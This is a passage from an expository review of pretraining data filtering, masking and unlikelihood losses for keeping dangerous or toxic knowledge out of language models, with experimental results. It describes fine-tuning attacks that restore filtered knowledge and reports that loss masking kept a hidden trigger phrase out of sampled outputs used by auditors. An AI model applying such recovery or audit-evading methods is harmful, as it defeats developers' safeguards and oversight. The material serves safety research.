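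Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, η is the learning rate, and c, which sets the strength of suppression, was 3 for the largest model and 5 for the others. In the weighted loss introduced earlier, suppression gives these documents' tokens a negative weight.

The filter removed the 20% of the corpus ranked most medical, with a recall of 99% and a precision of 45%. Suppression used only the top 5%, with a recall of 51% and a precision of 94%. If the filter removes a harmless document by mistake, the model only loses a training example, but if suppression uses that document, the model gets worse at harmless material.

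Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and counted how many tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering alone |
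|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The advantage of suppression grew quickly with model size, and suppression did little harm to general text prediction. But the attack still required very little training, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model.

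These counts are also far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two projects measured recovery differently. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it learns much medicine. When the filtered 521-million-parameter model had caught up on PubMed text, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was still 1.54 above the unfiltered model's. The gap had been 1.37 before fine-tuning, so the model had not regained any of its ability to answer medical questions. The factor of 20 therefore measures how long suppression delays fluent prediction of medical text, which is only part of what an attacker would want.

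With that caveat, the experiment separates the choice of unit from the choice of operation. The filter and the suppression steps both worked on whole documents, so the gain came entirely from using a stronger operation. At the largest size, recovery after token filtering without suppression took only 2.2 times as much effort as after document filtering.

The advantage of suppressing whole documents rather than individual tokens was modest when the two were compared directly. In the smallest model, two versions that suppressed only medical tokens multiplied the effort needed to recover the knowledge by 2.4 and 2.9, compared with 3.1 for whole documents. Errors in the token labels may explain some of the difference. There was also little to gain from selecting tokens, because about 73% of the tokens in these documents were medical. A larger training run might have to use documents that mix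 in more non-medical text, where selecting tokens could matter more.

### When a whole document is a sensible unit

Removing whole documents works best when the unwanted knowledge sits in specialist texts. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from the second training phase were scientific papers, mainly biomedical, or general web pages. Almost all of a virology paper may be relevant, so dropping the whole paper loses little unrelated text. Protein sequences are an even clearer case, since biologists have already classified them by virus and no sequence is partly viral in the way that a web page can be partly about medicine.

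The developer must also be able to do without the harmless text that is removed along with the dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues could discard tens of millions of documents because they had about 410 million, and they made up the difference by repeating a little of the rest. This is harder for a developer who is short of good data, and Rathi and Radford expect precision to matter most in that situation. The loss is also more serious when users need help with closely related harmless subjects. Chen and colleagues found that when their filter was too aggressive, the main losses were in benign chemistry and biology.

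Widening the category brings diminishing returns. In protein models with 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues compared removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans with removing all viral proteins and their relatives. The wider filter removed 42 times as many sequences, but its effect on viral protein prediction was only 1.6 times as large. It was still worthwhile in this case because it barely affected the prediction of other proteins. Widening a filter on a text corpus in the same way could harm the model's other abilities much more, because each extra document removed may also contain useful material.

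These filters accept such low precision to avoid the opposite problem, missing documents they should remove. Glarou and Jaggi calculate that the cutoff with the best balance of precision and recall would have left 15% of medical documents in their corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) handles labelling errors differently, by confining the flagged knowledge to parameters that the developer can later delete.

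## Removing medical tokens compared with removing medical documents

Most web pages mix subjects, while a specialist paper contains little besides its own. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford published the most direct comparison of document and token filters on ordinary web text. They trained four versions of language models from scratch, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. One version used all the text, one left out medical documents, one masked the loss on medical tokens, and one replaced medical tokens with a placeholder.

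The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field because models of this size learn some medicine but too little about weapons for a test to measure much. The models were supposed to retain biology, a neighbouring field. The researchers defined medicine mainly by the topics in three collections of medical test questions. Their definition included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and medical genetics, but excluded psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy and non-medical genetics. A filter therefore has to distinguish a sentence on how a virus makes people ill from one on how an outbreak spreads through a town, even when both appear in the same article.

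### From features to token labels

A language model can easily judge whether a document is medical, but there was no ready source of labels for single tokens. Rathi and Radford made their own labels with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activations from a few items in a large dictionary. These items are called features, and many respond to one recognisable subject. The autoencoder they used has about 16,000 features and works on a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

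One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and a second sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. The researchers discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left about 600 medical features. These ranged from general health information to research on a single drug.

A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. One feature is not enough because the most general ones also respond to plain biochemistry. A token next to a medical token also becomes medical if at least one medical feature responds to it at all, and this step repeats until no more labels change. In "insert the catheter", this extends the label to the whole phrase.

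Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used these labels only to train a classifier that needs less. They labelled 128,000 documents, about three-quarters academic papers and the rest web pages, and drew 8.2 million tokens from them, half medical and half not.

The classifier needed the text on both sides of a token, because the words that show whether a "virus" is medical may come after it. At any token, an ordinary language model has processed only the text up to that point. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small models, one predicting text from left to right and the other from right to left, and joined their internal representations. They then fitted a linear probe to the joined representations, which scores each token by a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation.

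| Model under the probe | F1 on web pages |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing 395-million-parameter model | 0.812 |
| A 65-million-parameter model trained to fill in hidden words | 0.834 |
| Two 61-million-parameter models, one per direction | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the training text from medical research | 0.877 |
| The same, with 113 million parameters each | 0.885 |
| The same, with 224 million parameters each | 0.894 |

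Most of the gain came from training small models for the purpose, and enlarging them added a little more. Classifiers with better test results also made better filters. When Rathi and Radford set every classifier to flag exactly 20% of the corpus, the better ones produced models that were worse at medicine for the same loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had seen the opposite with their weapons filter, but they tested their classifiers on synthetic documents, while Rathi and Radford used the kind of pages they meant to filter.

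### The cost of removing the same amount of medicine

Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with different filter cutoffs, which removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical text and on the text it should still predict well. Plotting these losses against each other shows the best tradeoffs available with each kind of filter. Token filtering was a Pareto improvement over document filtering, because it increased the loss on the other text less for the same increase in loss on medical text.

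To express the damage in a more intuitive unit, the researchers converted losses into compute. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with compute C_b. Then:

compute slowdown = C_f / C_b

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

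These slowdowns differ far more than the losses they are calculated from. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, roughly as a power law, L ∝ C^(−α) with a small exponent α. For two models trained with the same compute, the slowdown is therefore the ratio of their losses raised to the power 1/α. If α were 0.1, for example, the token filter's slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a medical loss 2.4 times the unfiltered model's, and the document filter's slowdown of 30 to a loss 1.4 times the unfiltered model's. The token-filtered model's loss would then be about 1.7 times the document-filtered model's, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the 230-fold difference in slowdown.

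The slowdown also grew with model size. Filtered models improve on medical text as they get larger, since they learn more about language in general. But their power law has a smaller exponent than that of the unfiltered models, so the gap between the two widens.

### Why the more accurate classifier made the worse filter

The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.941, well above the token classifier's 0.894, but its filter still did worse. The two scores measure different things, since a document classifier is counted as correct when it flags a document that is mostly about medicine, even if much of the text is about something else.

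Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents in the corpus had no medical tokens, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so had some medical tokens, but no more than a tenth, like the gardening page with its two sentences on poison. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, so at least 19% were more than a tenth medical and stayed in the corpus. Only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

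Measured in tokens, the document filter had a precision of about 50%. Its F1 on tokens would have been at most 0.67 even if it had caught every medical token in the corpus, and it fell far short of that. A better document classifier would barely help, as in the hypothetical corpus with the gardening pages. Token filtering should have less of an advantage in specialist papers, which contain little harmless text to save.

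### Exam questions and health questions

A high loss on medical text does not by itself prove that a model has learned little medicine, especially if the model was trained with masking. A model that never had to produce medical words learns to give them all a low probability, regardless of what it learned from processing them as context. Its loss on medical text then makes its medical knowledge look smaller than it is. Document-filtered models did learn to produce medical words, because many appeared in the pages that passed the filter.

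Multiple-choice tests are less exposed to this problem because the model only has to pick from the answers given. After short training on other multiple-choice questions, all the filtered models scored close to chance on the medical exam sets MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Models trained with token filtering scored lower than the document-filtered model on MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU, but about the same on the subjects meant to be kept. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other science or the humanities. The same pattern appeared when the researchers skipped the extra training and checked which answer text each model assigned the highest probability.

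Scores near chance make it hard to compare filters, so the researchers also trained the largest models to chat and asked them open health questions that people type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Document filtering lowered their quality somewhat, and token filtering lowered it much more. According to the paper's chart caption, correct answers became up to 20 times rarer than in the unfiltered model, and relevant or coherent ones about three times rarer. The main text gives different factors, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The four models did about equally well on general instructions, with a very slight loss from filtering in a single training run.

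The models' answers show more clearly what each filter removed. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also described food poisoning but gave salmonella and mould toxins as the cause. The model trained with masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and gave no indication that it is a disease. The model trained with token removal described it as the formation of a larger cell through cell division, then repeated itself. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models started comparing temperatures.

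In a dangerous field, the document-filtered model's wrong answer is the worrying one, because the model has learned closely related material and needs only a few corrections.

### Restoring the medicine by fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford then simulated an attacker with access to the parameters. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, using the learning rate that worked fastest for that model, and counted the training tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they applied the unlearning method RMU to an unfiltered model.

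At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while masking took 3 times as many and token removal 13 times. Before the attack, RMU had looked by far the strongest, with a loss on medical text about three times that of the model trained with token removal. Most of this difference disappeared within a couple of steps. The filtered models improved gradually, as a model does when it learns something new.

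Removing medical tokens was more than four times as hard to undo as masking them, although both filters acted on the same tokens. This is probably because masking leaves medical words in the context, where the model can still learn to use them. Masking was twice as hard to undo as document filtering.

*DETER* (November 2026) is the closest to an independent replication. Glarou and Jaggi used the same medical target, corpus and kind of token classifier, and included token removal as a baseline for their own method. The table gives the increase in loss over an unfiltered model on the correct answers to medical and biology questions, before any fine-tuning. The last column compares the number of PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model.

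| Model size (parameters) | Medical questions, document filter | Medical questions, token removal | Biology questions, document filter | Biology questions, token removal | Fine-tuning needed, token removal relative to documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.26 times |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.51 times |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.50 times |
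| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 | 2.16 times |

These results confirm that token removal takes out more medical knowledge than document removal and that the difference grows with size, but they do not confirm that token removal offers a better tradeoff. It did roughly twice as much damage as document removal to both medicine and biology. For both filters and at every size, the medical loss rose by about three to four times as much as the biology loss.

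These results do not refute the better tradeoff either. Each row of the table uses only one setting per filter, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the token filter's setting to suit a comparison with suppression. They tried three other settings of the token filter, but only in the smallest model, and compared those on general text and fine-tuning rather than on biology. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter's medical damage might have reduced biology performance more than the token filter did. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the token filter also achieved its larger effect by hiding 15% of the corpus, while the document filter discarded 20%. The biology figures come from only 454 questions. Settling the matter would take a sweep like Rathi and Radford's, scored on questions as well as text.

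The advantage in fine-tuning was also smaller in *DETER*. Token removal was about twice as hard to undo as document filtering at 1 billion parameters, compared with almost nine times as hard at 1.8 billion in Rathi and Radford's figures. Some of the difference may be due to model size, since the ratio was rising with size, and some to the different optimiser and classifiers. The measurement is also crude, because each fine-tuning step uses 40,960 tokens and the billion-parameter models in *DETER* caught up after about two and a half steps with document filtering and five and a half with token removal.

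However, the evidence favours token removal when we compare how much medicine was still missing after the models had caught up on PubMed text. At 521 million parameters, the remaining gap in loss on medical questions was 2.34 with token removal in *DETER*, compared with the 1.54 already reported for document filtering. Two models that predicted the papers equally well differed in how much medicine they could use to answer questions.

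### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

The experiments with 4chan posts suggested that a model must see bad text before it can learn to avoid it. If that held for knowledge too, a developer who filtered out a dangerous subject would lose control over how the model responds to questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence while answering general instructions as usual. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on questions not used in training.

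The model trained with token removal learned best to distinguish health questions from general instructions. It refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing general instructions notably more often. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model refused general instructions almost as often as health questions. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the methods ranked in the same order, though document filtering did somewhat better.

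Their explanation is that the model can refuse medical questions without understanding medicine, because it only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxic text, which consists largely of ordinary words the model has seen thousands of times in other contexts. A document-filtered model falls in between, presumably because the pages that passed the filter contained a fair amount of medicine, which makes unfamiliarity a less reliable signal.

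Further tests support this account but also expose its main weakness. The researchers fitted linear probes to the models' internal representations and found that filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as models grew. But token-filtered models were much worse at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers than both unfiltered and document-filtered models. The researchers ran this second test only on models with 61 million parameters.

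Everything in the removed field is equally unfamiliar to such a model, so later safety training cannot draw finer distinctions than the filter did. A developer who wants the model to discuss strokes but not infections could hardly train it to follow that rule, and would have to leave neurology in the corpus from the start.

### Wrong labels

Errors in the labels hurt, and the first few errors hurt most. To measure this, Rathi and Radford took the output of their best token classifier and flipped each label with a fixed probability r, so that medical became non-medical and the reverse. The classifier already agreed with the autoencoder's labels only 89% of the time, and a flip occasionally corrects a mistake, so the total share of wrong labels is:

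error rate = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r

Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the compute slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate. A small increase in errors greatly reduced effectiveness when the error rate was low, but made little difference once the rate was high because little effectiveness remained.

The researchers deal with poor labels by lowering the cutoff until the filter catches nearly all medical tokens, accepting that it also removes a lot of other text, and training a larger model. A large model can still learn other subjects because the filter removes only part of the text about them. In their masking experiments, stricter filters brought larger models closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere, but also made the models worse at everything.

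This experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion that a bad classifier can be a good filter. The researchers loosened the cutoff of their best classifier, which still ranks tokens well even when it flags too many. A classifier that confuses medicine with other subjects ranks tokens badly, so reaching high recall with it could mean discarding far more of the corpus. Random flips are also mild in one respect, because they spread errors evenly across topics. A real classifier may miss an entire topic, which the model would then learn in full.

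### Token filters from document labels

For many dangerous subjects, no autoencoder will have a convenient set of features, so Rathi and Radford tried training the token classifier on coarser labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole sentences or whole documents, and each token was given the same label as its sentence or document. Many of these token labels are wrong, such as a medical label on the word "and" or on a paragraph about hospital parking.

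The resulting classifiers were only slightly worse at labelling single tokens than one trained on token labels. They were also slightly worse as filters, and the gap widened as the models grew, but they still worked, probably because the errors largely cancel out. Words like "and" appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so they don't help a simple probe predict the label, while "catheter" appears almost only in medical ones.

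In a related test, the researchers trained a weak classifier on a 13-million-parameter model and used its labels to train a classifier built on the 224-million-parameter models. The second classifier outperformed the first when the labels were for tokens, but was consistently worse when they were for whole documents. This may be because the same text provides hundreds of token labels but only one document label, so the mistakes average out only for the token classifier.

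A developer can thus choose the unit to label separately from the unit to remove. They can buy document-level labels, which are cheap and easy for a person to check, and still filter individual tokens.

### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Applying these results to a large commercial model and a dangerous subject requires inference, and the difference in model size is the easiest part to address. Two later projects found, as Rathi and Radford had, that filtering has a larger effect as models grow. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with and without text on subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well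 protein models predicted the effects of mutations as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. Both projects removed entire categories of data, so their results are evidence that filtering works at scale, but not that removing tokens works better than removing documents.

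The evidence on fine-tuning seems to conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less of it to recover, as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. Much of the conflict may come from how much pretraining the models had. The protein models all trained on the same number of tokens, while in *DETER* larger models trained on proportionally more text. Undoing token removal in *DETER* took 0.16 million tokens of fine-tuning for the smallest model and 0.23 million for the largest, but the share of pretraining fell from about 0.007% to 0.001%. The absolute amount matters more to an attacker, who has to do all of the fine-tuning whatever its share of pretraining, and it was tiny for both models.

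Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse. A sufficiently capable model could work out a dangerous subject from the few passages that the filter misses, or from a handful of documents found with a search tool. They argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject does so in writing, which gives a monitoring system much more to examine.

The choice of medicine is a harder limitation to address. Medicine has its own vocabulary, which makes it easier for a classifier to find and for a model to learn to refuse. Offensive hacking uses the same words as the defence of computer systems, and often the same code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this pair as an open question for data filtering because the harmful and beneficial abilities are so closely intertwined. Roland and colleagues filtered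 out cybersecurity as a whole subject, without trying to keep the defensive half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes, from evidence up to early that year, that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A token filter can find the sentence on poison in a gardening page, but it has no obvious way to identify the part of a programming lesson that makes someone a better attacker.

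That difficulty is related to what the classifier flags, which is tokens about medicine. A developer would ideally remove the tokens that make the model better at medicine, and the two sets only partly overlap. A passage on how to read a diagnostic table might contain no medical words and still help with medical questions. Similarly, models derived forbidden answers from harmless lists of side effects. Rathi and Radford suggest selecting tokens by their measured influence on the unwanted ability, using methods like that of Grosse and colleagues. Nobody has yet filtered a pretraining corpus that way at scale, and computing the gradients would take far more compute than running a small classifier.

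For knowledge with both good and bad uses, the researchers propose a filtered model for the public and a complete one for vetted users, instead of a finer filter. Their experiments on timing suggest that this doesn't require two full training runs. Masking medical tokens only after the first 40% of training made the filter about ten times less effective, so most of the protection comes from filtering early. A developer could filter from the start, then add the medical text back at the end to make the second model. This would take the developer a reasonable amount of training, and the researchers expect that an attacker would still need a lot to recover the knowledge. The small amounts of fine-tuning in *DETER* make that expectation doubtful, at least if the attacker only wants to predict medical text.

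## Showing a model toxic sentences without training it to write them

Masking the loss on medical words left Rathi and Radford's models with more medical knowledge than removing the words did, probably because the words still appeared in the models' input. A developer may want a model to see toxic text in the same way, because a model that moderates comments has to recognise insults but should not write them. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a pretraining method for this purpose, called SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate).

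### How Dolma deleted toxic sentences

The experiments started from OLMo 1B, whose training corpus had already had much of its toxic text removed. In building that three-trillion-token corpus, described in *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) chose a different unit for each kind of unwanted content. On web pages, they scored every sentence with two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or similar material, and deleted those above 0.4. This removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. A cutoff of 0.0004 removed about a third and generally produced better test models, but it would have left the corpus too small.

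Soldaini and colleagues deleted pages that contained more than five email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses. On pages with five or fewer, they replaced each one with a placeholder. They deleted any Reddit post that contained such details, because Reddit posts are often very short. In their tests, the choice between deleting and replacing made no difference to the trained model, as one would expect when the rules affected only about one page in 5,000.

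Under all these rules the model never reads the flagged text. SLUNG leaves the text in place and changes only the loss.

### Two losses for risky tokens

Each token gets a label lₜ, which is 1 if the token is risky to generate and 0 if it is safe. In the notation used earlier for the weighted loss, the SLUNG loss is:

L(θ) = − Σₜ [ (1 − lₜ) · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) + lₜ · f(xₜ) ]

Safe tokens keep the ordinary loss. For risky tokens the developer chooses the function f, and Wang and colleagues tested two versions:

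masking: f(xₜ) = 0

unlikelihood: f(xₜ) = log(1 − p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ))

Masking avoids training the model to make a risky token more likely, while unlikelihood loss trains it to make the token less likely. With unlikelihood loss, a risky token adds 3.0 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.95, but only 0.01 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01.

Unlikelihood loss is gentler than reversing the sign of the ordinary loss, which is the simplest form of unlearning. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score. Unlikelihood loss lowers a risky token's score with a gradient of size p, the token's probability, so the effect fades as the token becomes improbable. With the sign reversed, the gradient has size 1 − p, which is largest for tokens the model would hardly ever write, and the loss can fall without limit.

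A model can learn from a sentence that carries no loss. Suppose a forum page reads, "You worthless piece of rubbish. The moderators removed this comment for abuse." A classifier labels the first sentence risky and the second safe. Masking removes the loss on the first sentence, so the model isn't trained to write the insult, but it still has to predict "removed" after "The moderators". The best evidence for "removed" over, say, "praised" is the insult. Attention carries information forward from the model's internal representations of the insult. If the prediction is poor, the gradient flows back along the same path and changes the parameters that produced those representations. Over many such pages, the model learns to represent insults in a way that helps it predict how people react to them.

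This only works if safe text follows the risky text and depends on it. Under masking, the model learns nothing from a toxic sentence at the end of a document, because there are no later tokens to predict from it.

### Recognising toxic comments and writing them

Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B near the end of its original training and repeated the last 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, because training from scratch would have cost too much. They replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. These posts came to about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total.

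Dolma's sentence classifier then sorted the Reddit text into three bands. Almost half of it, 97 million tokens, was in sentences scoring below 0.0001, which the researchers treated as safe. Only 34 million tokens were in sentences scoring above 0.99, so dropping the documents would have discarded nearly three safe tokens for every definitely toxic one. The table gives the loss applied to each band in training each model, and the model's perplexity on harmless Reddit text it had not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

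| Model | Safe sentences (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Safe sentences only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| SLUNG with masking | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
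| SLUNG with unlikelihood | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

The researchers measured how readily the models write toxic text by having them continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with the Perspective API. They measured how well the models recognize toxic text by fitting a linear classifier to each model's last layer of activations and testing whether it could separate toxic from harmless text in CivilComments, a public collection of online comments.

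Ordinary training on the Reddit posts produced the model that wrote the most toxic text, by a clear margin. The original OLMo 1B wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the model with ordinary training and wrote much less of it. No other model did better than them on both tests, and this remained true after all the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions.

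The most informative comparison is between masking and training on safe sentences only. Both models were trained to predict the same kind of Reddit text, but only the masked model had toxic sentences in its context. The model trained on safe sentences recognized toxicity no better than the original OLMo 1B, so the improvement from masking came from the toxic context and not from Reddit's style or subjects. The experiments with 4chan posts had no such control.

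It is less obvious why masking should beat ordinary training at recognition. Perhaps a representation that doesn't have to help predict the next insult can specialise in what the insult means for later text. The test is also narrow, because a linear classifier can show that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it when it answers someone.

In shorter runs of 1 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. Recognition improved steadily as the amount grew, both with masking and with ordinary training, but output toxicity rose much less with masking. Unlikelihood loss kept its good tradeoff only when there was little toxic text. They trained each model once, so small differences between them may be chance.

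### What a wrong label costs

The two SLUNG models in the table treat the middle band of possibly toxic sentences differently. When Wang and colleagues applied unlikelihood loss to this band as well, the model got slightly worse, so they restricted the loss to sentences scoring above 0.99. Masking could cover both bands without visible harm.

The reason is that when a harmless sentence is mislabeled as toxic, masking removes it as a training target but keeps it as context, whereas unlikelihood loss trains the model not to write it. For the same reason, Glarou and Jaggi had set a stricter cutoff for suppression than for filtering.

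Even with the stricter cutoff, unlikelihood loss did some damage. Perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 18.78 for the original model, 17.14 after training with masking, and 17.91 with unlikelihood loss, so the improvement was only a little over half as large as with masking. Ordinary training, which differed only in the loss on the definitely toxic sentences, reached 17.41. Changing the loss on those 34 million tokens, less than 1% of the run, was therefore enough to make the model worse at predicting harmless posts. Perplexity on Dolma text stayed at 10.82 or 10.83 for all four models with added Reddit text, so the damage was limited to text that resembled the toxic posts.

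Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss pushes the model away from Reddit's way of writing in general. The formula suggests a more specific cause, which is that a sentence-level label covers every word and unlikelihood loss penalizes the most predictable words most heavily. In "You worthless piece of rubbish", "of" is almost certain after "piece", so it may receive a far larger penalty than the insult itself. If this is right, labelling only the offensive words would help unlikelihood loss a great deal and masking only a little. Wang and colleagues did not compare label sizes for toxic text, but their second experiment used much finer labels.

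### Facts about authors the model does not name

The second experiment was about copyright. A developer might want a model to know about a work without reproducing it. Wang and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, as a stand-in for copyrighted material and treated the authors' names as the risky tokens. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone, then asked it the questions. GPT-4o judged whether the responses were correct.

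| Model | Responses containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| SLUNG with masking | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| SLUNG with unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often copied names from the question. The SLUNG models mostly wrote "she" or "he" instead, or left out the subject of the sentence. They kept about 70% to 75% of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement in fully correct answers.

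In the training text, a name usually comes before the facts, so predicting the facts teaches the model what goes with the name. In this experiment the researchers knew exactly which tokens were names, and unlikelihood loss did about as well as masking on facts and slightly better at avoiding names. That is consistent with its trouble on Reddit coming from the labels, but doesn't prove it, since the two experiments also differ in task and scale. The researchers tested only ordinary questions, not whether a determined user could get the model to produce a name.

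### Visible context as a leak

SLUNG is useful because it lets a model learn to understand text without being trained to write it. If a developer wants the model to stay ignorant of a subject, that same learning gives the model knowledge the developer wanted to keep out, as with the masked poison recipe on the gardening page.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) fine-tuned a small, 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on company emails, 100 of which ended with an invented signature containing an address and phone number. Given the start of the signature, the model reproduced the rest in all 100 attempts after ordinary training and in none after training with loss masking.

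In a second test, researchers hid a nonsense phrase in the middle of 100 emails and added a fixed notice at the end. They masked the phrase but not the notice. The model never wrote the phrase on its own, but when someone else supplied it, the model responded with the notice 89% of the time, compared with 75% without masking. The model learned what the phrase meant because it had to predict the text that came after it. A signature ends an email, so little text follows it for the model to learn from. The result is worrying for safety auditors, because sampling a model's output is one way to look for hidden triggers, and masking kept this trigger out of the samples.

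Exact labels do not solve the problem. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about 10% of the tokens in ordinary text with wrong ones, and separated the text a model reads from the text it learns to predict:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁; θ)

In ordinary training, the context c and the targets y are the same text. Plausible wrong tokens, to which another model had assigned a high probability at that point, did less damage than random ones when they appeared only in the targets, but more when they appeared only in the context. A model can presumably learn to ignore a word that is obviously out of place, but a plausible one misleads it about what comes next.

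The researchers then put plausible wrong tokens in both places and used their exact positions to try to limit the damage. Masking the loss at those positions undid none of the damage, leaving one model slightly worse than with no intervention and the other about the same. Keeping the loss but adding an input signal that marked each wrong token as unreliable undid about 40% of the damage in both models. The wrong tokens were misplaced words, not dangerous facts, so the percentages don't carry over to capability removal. But the results show that a perfect list of unwanted tokens can be useless if the intervention acts on the wrong role of the token.

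### Marking dangerous sentences

Developers can also use marks in the input if they decide not to keep a model ignorant of hazardous material. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) continued the pretraining of existing models on hazardous biology papers, with a special marker token before the most hazardous sentences. The models learned to predict those sentences as usual, and the loss excluded only the marker. In fine-tuning, each hazardous question appeared twice, once with the marker and the real answer, and once without the marker and with a refusal. Users query the finished model without the marker, the condition in which it was trained to refuse.

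With the marker method, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. Its average on three parts of MMLU fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals without the hazardous answers lowered WMDP accuracy to 1.9%, but MMLU fell to 47.9% because the model also refused many harmless questions. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 with the marker method.

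Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answer it is refusing to give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the marked fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. The correlation is moderate, but it is consistent with Rathi and Radford's results, in which small token-filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

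The drawback is that all the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. Lee and colleagues assume that a company runs the model on its own servers and controls the marker. Typing the marker into a question did not unlock the answers, but the method is not meant to withstand someone who can download and retrain the parameters.

### Masking a single marker token

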